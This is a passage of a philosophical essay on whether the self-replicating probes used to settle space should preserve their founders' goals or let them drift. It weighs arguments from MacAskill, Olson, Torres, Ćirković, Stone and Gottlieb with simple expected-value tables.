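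They probably would, but they might want something terrible. The commenter's view is strongest for descendants who start with roughly our concerns and then learn more. It gives no reason for optimism about a lineage whose directive has decayed into pure replication. Some people hope that sufficiently intelligent minds will discover moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that such truth exists, and adds that knowing it would not be enough to make them act on it, since many brilliant people know how much suffering meat production causes and eat meat anyway.

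In the model, the dispute is over the size of *d*, the average value per unit after drift. The founders with a 60% chance of having good goals have a payload worth 0.2 per unit on average, so they should preserve their goals if drift leads to nothing of value. If the settlers would instead improve on those goals and reach an average of 0.3, preservation gives a total value of 18.1, while a 90% chance of drift gives 26.1. Founders who favour preservation therefore need a reason to think that unplanned change would do worse, not just confidence that their own goals are good.

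The founders can also avoid part of the choice by telling settlers to keep reflecting and to act on their conclusions, since a change that the original goals approve still counts as preservation. If advanced AI can lock in many kinds of goal, as *AGI and Lock-In* argues, it could lock in an instruction to stay open-minded. That instruction would need as much protection as any other, since settlers could lose their willingness to listen just as they could lose their interest in happiness. The founders would still have to decide what counts as good reflection, but they could be wrong about many moral questions without making the errors permanent.

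Doing nothing does not leave the future open either. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that several developments fairly likely to come within our lifetimes could have extremely persistent effects, and that we can predict whether those effects are good or bad in expectation. He is responding to the view that only extinction has effects that reliably last, so people who care about the far future should concentrate on survival. In a summary for Forethought, he says these developments include the widespread settlement of space, institutions that AI enforces, extreme concentration of power, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and minds that can make lasting changes to themselves. He is not very confident that they will happen.

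MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, adds that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Space settlement is an obvious way this could happen. A government that controlled every launch site for a century could use that time to send out probes that enforced its values for billions of years.

The people who have that opportunity may be the wrong ones to use it. Olson expects the first launchers to resemble a cult. Because nobody can reliably reverse a launch, they would want absolute certainty about their moral mission. They would recruit people willing to commit fully, work in secret to avoid sabotage, and expel dissenters who might change the goal. He also thinks they would have an incentive to stop anyone else from launching later, by violence if necessary. If he is right, the people who work hardest to preserve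 their goals are among the least likely to have examined them, and the fourth row of the table deserves more weight than the second.

Olson's argument is speculative, and a government or a broad coalition could also launch probes, but the argument is still a reason not to leave launching to whoever is most eager. Even people who want to keep the universe empty could end up behaving the same way, because Olson thinks they would have to launch probes to keep others out. The payload of those probes would be worth almost exactly zero on the scale used here.

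### Settlers who grow apart

In the model so far, each site's goals affect only its own resources. Torres, who writes on existential risk, argued in the magazine Nautilus in 2018 that settlers with different goals would threaten one another and that settling space could make human extinction more likely.

The argument starts from the claim that settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop separate cultures until they could hardly understand one another. Some might doubt that the others were conscious and so feel no obligation to spare them. Each group would arm itself in case the others were hostile, and the others would take this as a threat. States on Earth can keep such fears in check by force, but no government could act in time across interstellar distances. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take more than 80 years to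 reach the star Gliese 581, and its report would take another 20 to get back. Threats of retaliation would fail too, because a victim surrounded by billions of species could not tell which had attacked.

The point about government seems right. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023) reports an estimate by Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. He estimated that political control could extend about six light-months, roughly an eighth of the way to the nearest star. But the argument depends on drift from the start. If every probe restored its mind from the same archive, the settlers would not grow apart, and they would have little to fight about. They would still need to be confident that their neighbours had not drifted, since a mistaken suspicion could start the same arms race. Preservation would also not help if rival groups had launched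 with different goals.

Ćirković accepts that settlement leads to diversity but denies that diversity leads to war. He traces aggression and territoriality to natural selection and expects beings who design themselves to leave these traits behind. Like Sandberg, he thinks defenders could make plunder pointless by destroying their own resources, and he adds that billions of stars would have no defenders. He also dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres mentions. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and at least 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 suns.

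Ćirković argues that staying on Earth would not prevent divergence, since people will redesign themselves here too, and that enemies on one planet can reach each other far more easily. He thinks Torres's argument, applied consistently, would require suppressing diversity everywhere, which he finds repugnant. He argues that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. Staying on Earth would also leave the universe to any aliens who expanded.

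Part of this reply undermines the rest. To show that settlers with absurd goals would be rare, Ćirković argues that a civilisation bent on making spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. This is selection, which he expects advanced beings to escape, and the winner is close to a pure replicator. If he is right about the spaceships, diversity might bring little war, but most resources could still go to lineages that care only about spreading. His objection to uniformity is more serious. Anyone who values freedom to diverge for its own sake has to count its loss as a disadvantage of goal preservation, and the model leaves out that loss unless it lowers *g*.

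Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries that a single settlement could destroy everyone, for example by releasing hostile self-replicating probes or triggering vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space that would spread at the speed of light and tear matter apart. Each new settlement adds another possible source of such a disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one in a trillion chance per century of causing one, the chance of a disaster would be about 10% per century, and the chance of getting through 10,000 years without one would be about 0.005%.

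Goal drift matters here because it makes the systems independent. Stone's follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), notes that if every system ran the same program, the chance of disaster would be close to either 0 or 1, depending on what the program did. It describes preventing divergence as the most tractable solution, for example by sending the same AI to every star. This works if the shared program never attempts anything dangerous. If the program routinely ran an experiment with a small risk of accident, 100 billion identical copies would be as bad as 100 billion different civilisations running the same experiment.

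The strength of the argument depends largely on unsettled physics. Stone's own estimate of the probability that such disasters are possible and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies between 20% and 70%. One reader of the essay objected that settlers could defend themselves against hostile probes and that most of the other disasters rest on shaky physics. Another pointed out that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually be out of reach of one another's disasters, so some of the value would survive. That seems correct, so Stone's argument is strong for each group of galaxies but not for the whole reachable universe.

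Stone still declines to choose a plan, partly to avoid helping to lock in a goal. Stone thinks the worst outcome would be the preservation of a bad payload, which would trap a civilisation in astronomical suffering. The 2025 essay suggests leaving a back door through which somebody could destroy a galaxy in that state. A back door would limit the loss in the fourth row of the table, but a single site whose goals had drifted might use it to destroy a happy galaxy.

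### How the verdict depends on ethics

All these totals depend on the assumptions that happiness and suffering of equal intensity cancel out, and that creating a happy life is as good as improving an existing one by the same amount. Many people reject one or both assumptions.

Gottlieb compares two ratios: how much happiness a person would require to make up for each unit of suffering, and how much happiness the future will probably contain for each unit of suffering. He finds the first using a thought experiment from David Althaus, in which a person decides how many people would have to live in a utopia before they would create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. The more people they require, the more weight they give to suffering.

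Suppose that each unit of the good payload contains 1.05 of happiness and 0.05 of suffering, so its net value is still 1, and that each unit of the bad payload contains 0.05 of happiness and 1.05 of suffering. Suppose also that drifted probes and pure replicators feel nothing.

| Expansion | Equal weight | Suffering counts 100 times as much | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure replicators | 0 | 0 | 0 |
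| Good payload, preserved | 89.1 | −352 | −4.5 |
| Good payload that drifts | 9 | −36 | −0.5 |
| Bad payload, preserved | −89.1 | −9,351 | −94 |

The good payload contains 21 times as much happiness as suffering, so anyone who gives suffering more than 21 times the weight of happiness should oppose it. On that view, drift improves even the good payload if it replaces a mostly happy universe with unfeeling machines, but makes it worse if the machines suffer more than the original settlers would have, as Tomasik fears. Someone who cares mainly about suffering therefore needs to know what the probes would turn into before deciding whether to protect their directive.

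Gottlieb leans towards settling space, though without much confidence. He doubts that giving somewhat more weight to suffering would change his view, because he expects technology to supply what people want with less harm. For example, settlers would have good reason to develop meat grown without animals, since raising cattle in a space colony is impractical. This example supports him only if settlers keep caring about the remaining harm, because the same civilisation could give up livestock and run programs that suffer instead.

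Someone who cares about average welfare would reject Shulman's claim that half the universe is half as good. If the Locusts felt nothing, the Eudaimonians would have the same average welfare in half the galaxies as in all of them. Goal preservation would matter as much as before, because future people would be so numerous that their lives would almost entirely determine the average.

A strict person-affecting view changes more. On this view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and someone who never exists misses out on nothing, so creating a trillion happy people is no improvement, however well the probes preserve their goals. Many people who hold such views still think it wrong to create miserable lives. For them, a payload of new people could only do harm or make no difference, so even a 1% chance of the bad payload would be a reason not to launch.

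Existing people would still count on the strict view, so preserving the directive to treat them well would matter if the probes carried their stored minds and a running copy counted as the same person.

On a moderate version, new happy lives have some value, though less than improvements to existing ones. This restores most of the value at stake. Gottlieb puts the expected number of future people at 10¹⁵ or more without assuming population growth. If each future life counted for a millionth of a present one, 10¹⁵ of them would count for as much as a billion present lives, and Bostrom's 10³⁸ would count for as much as 10³².
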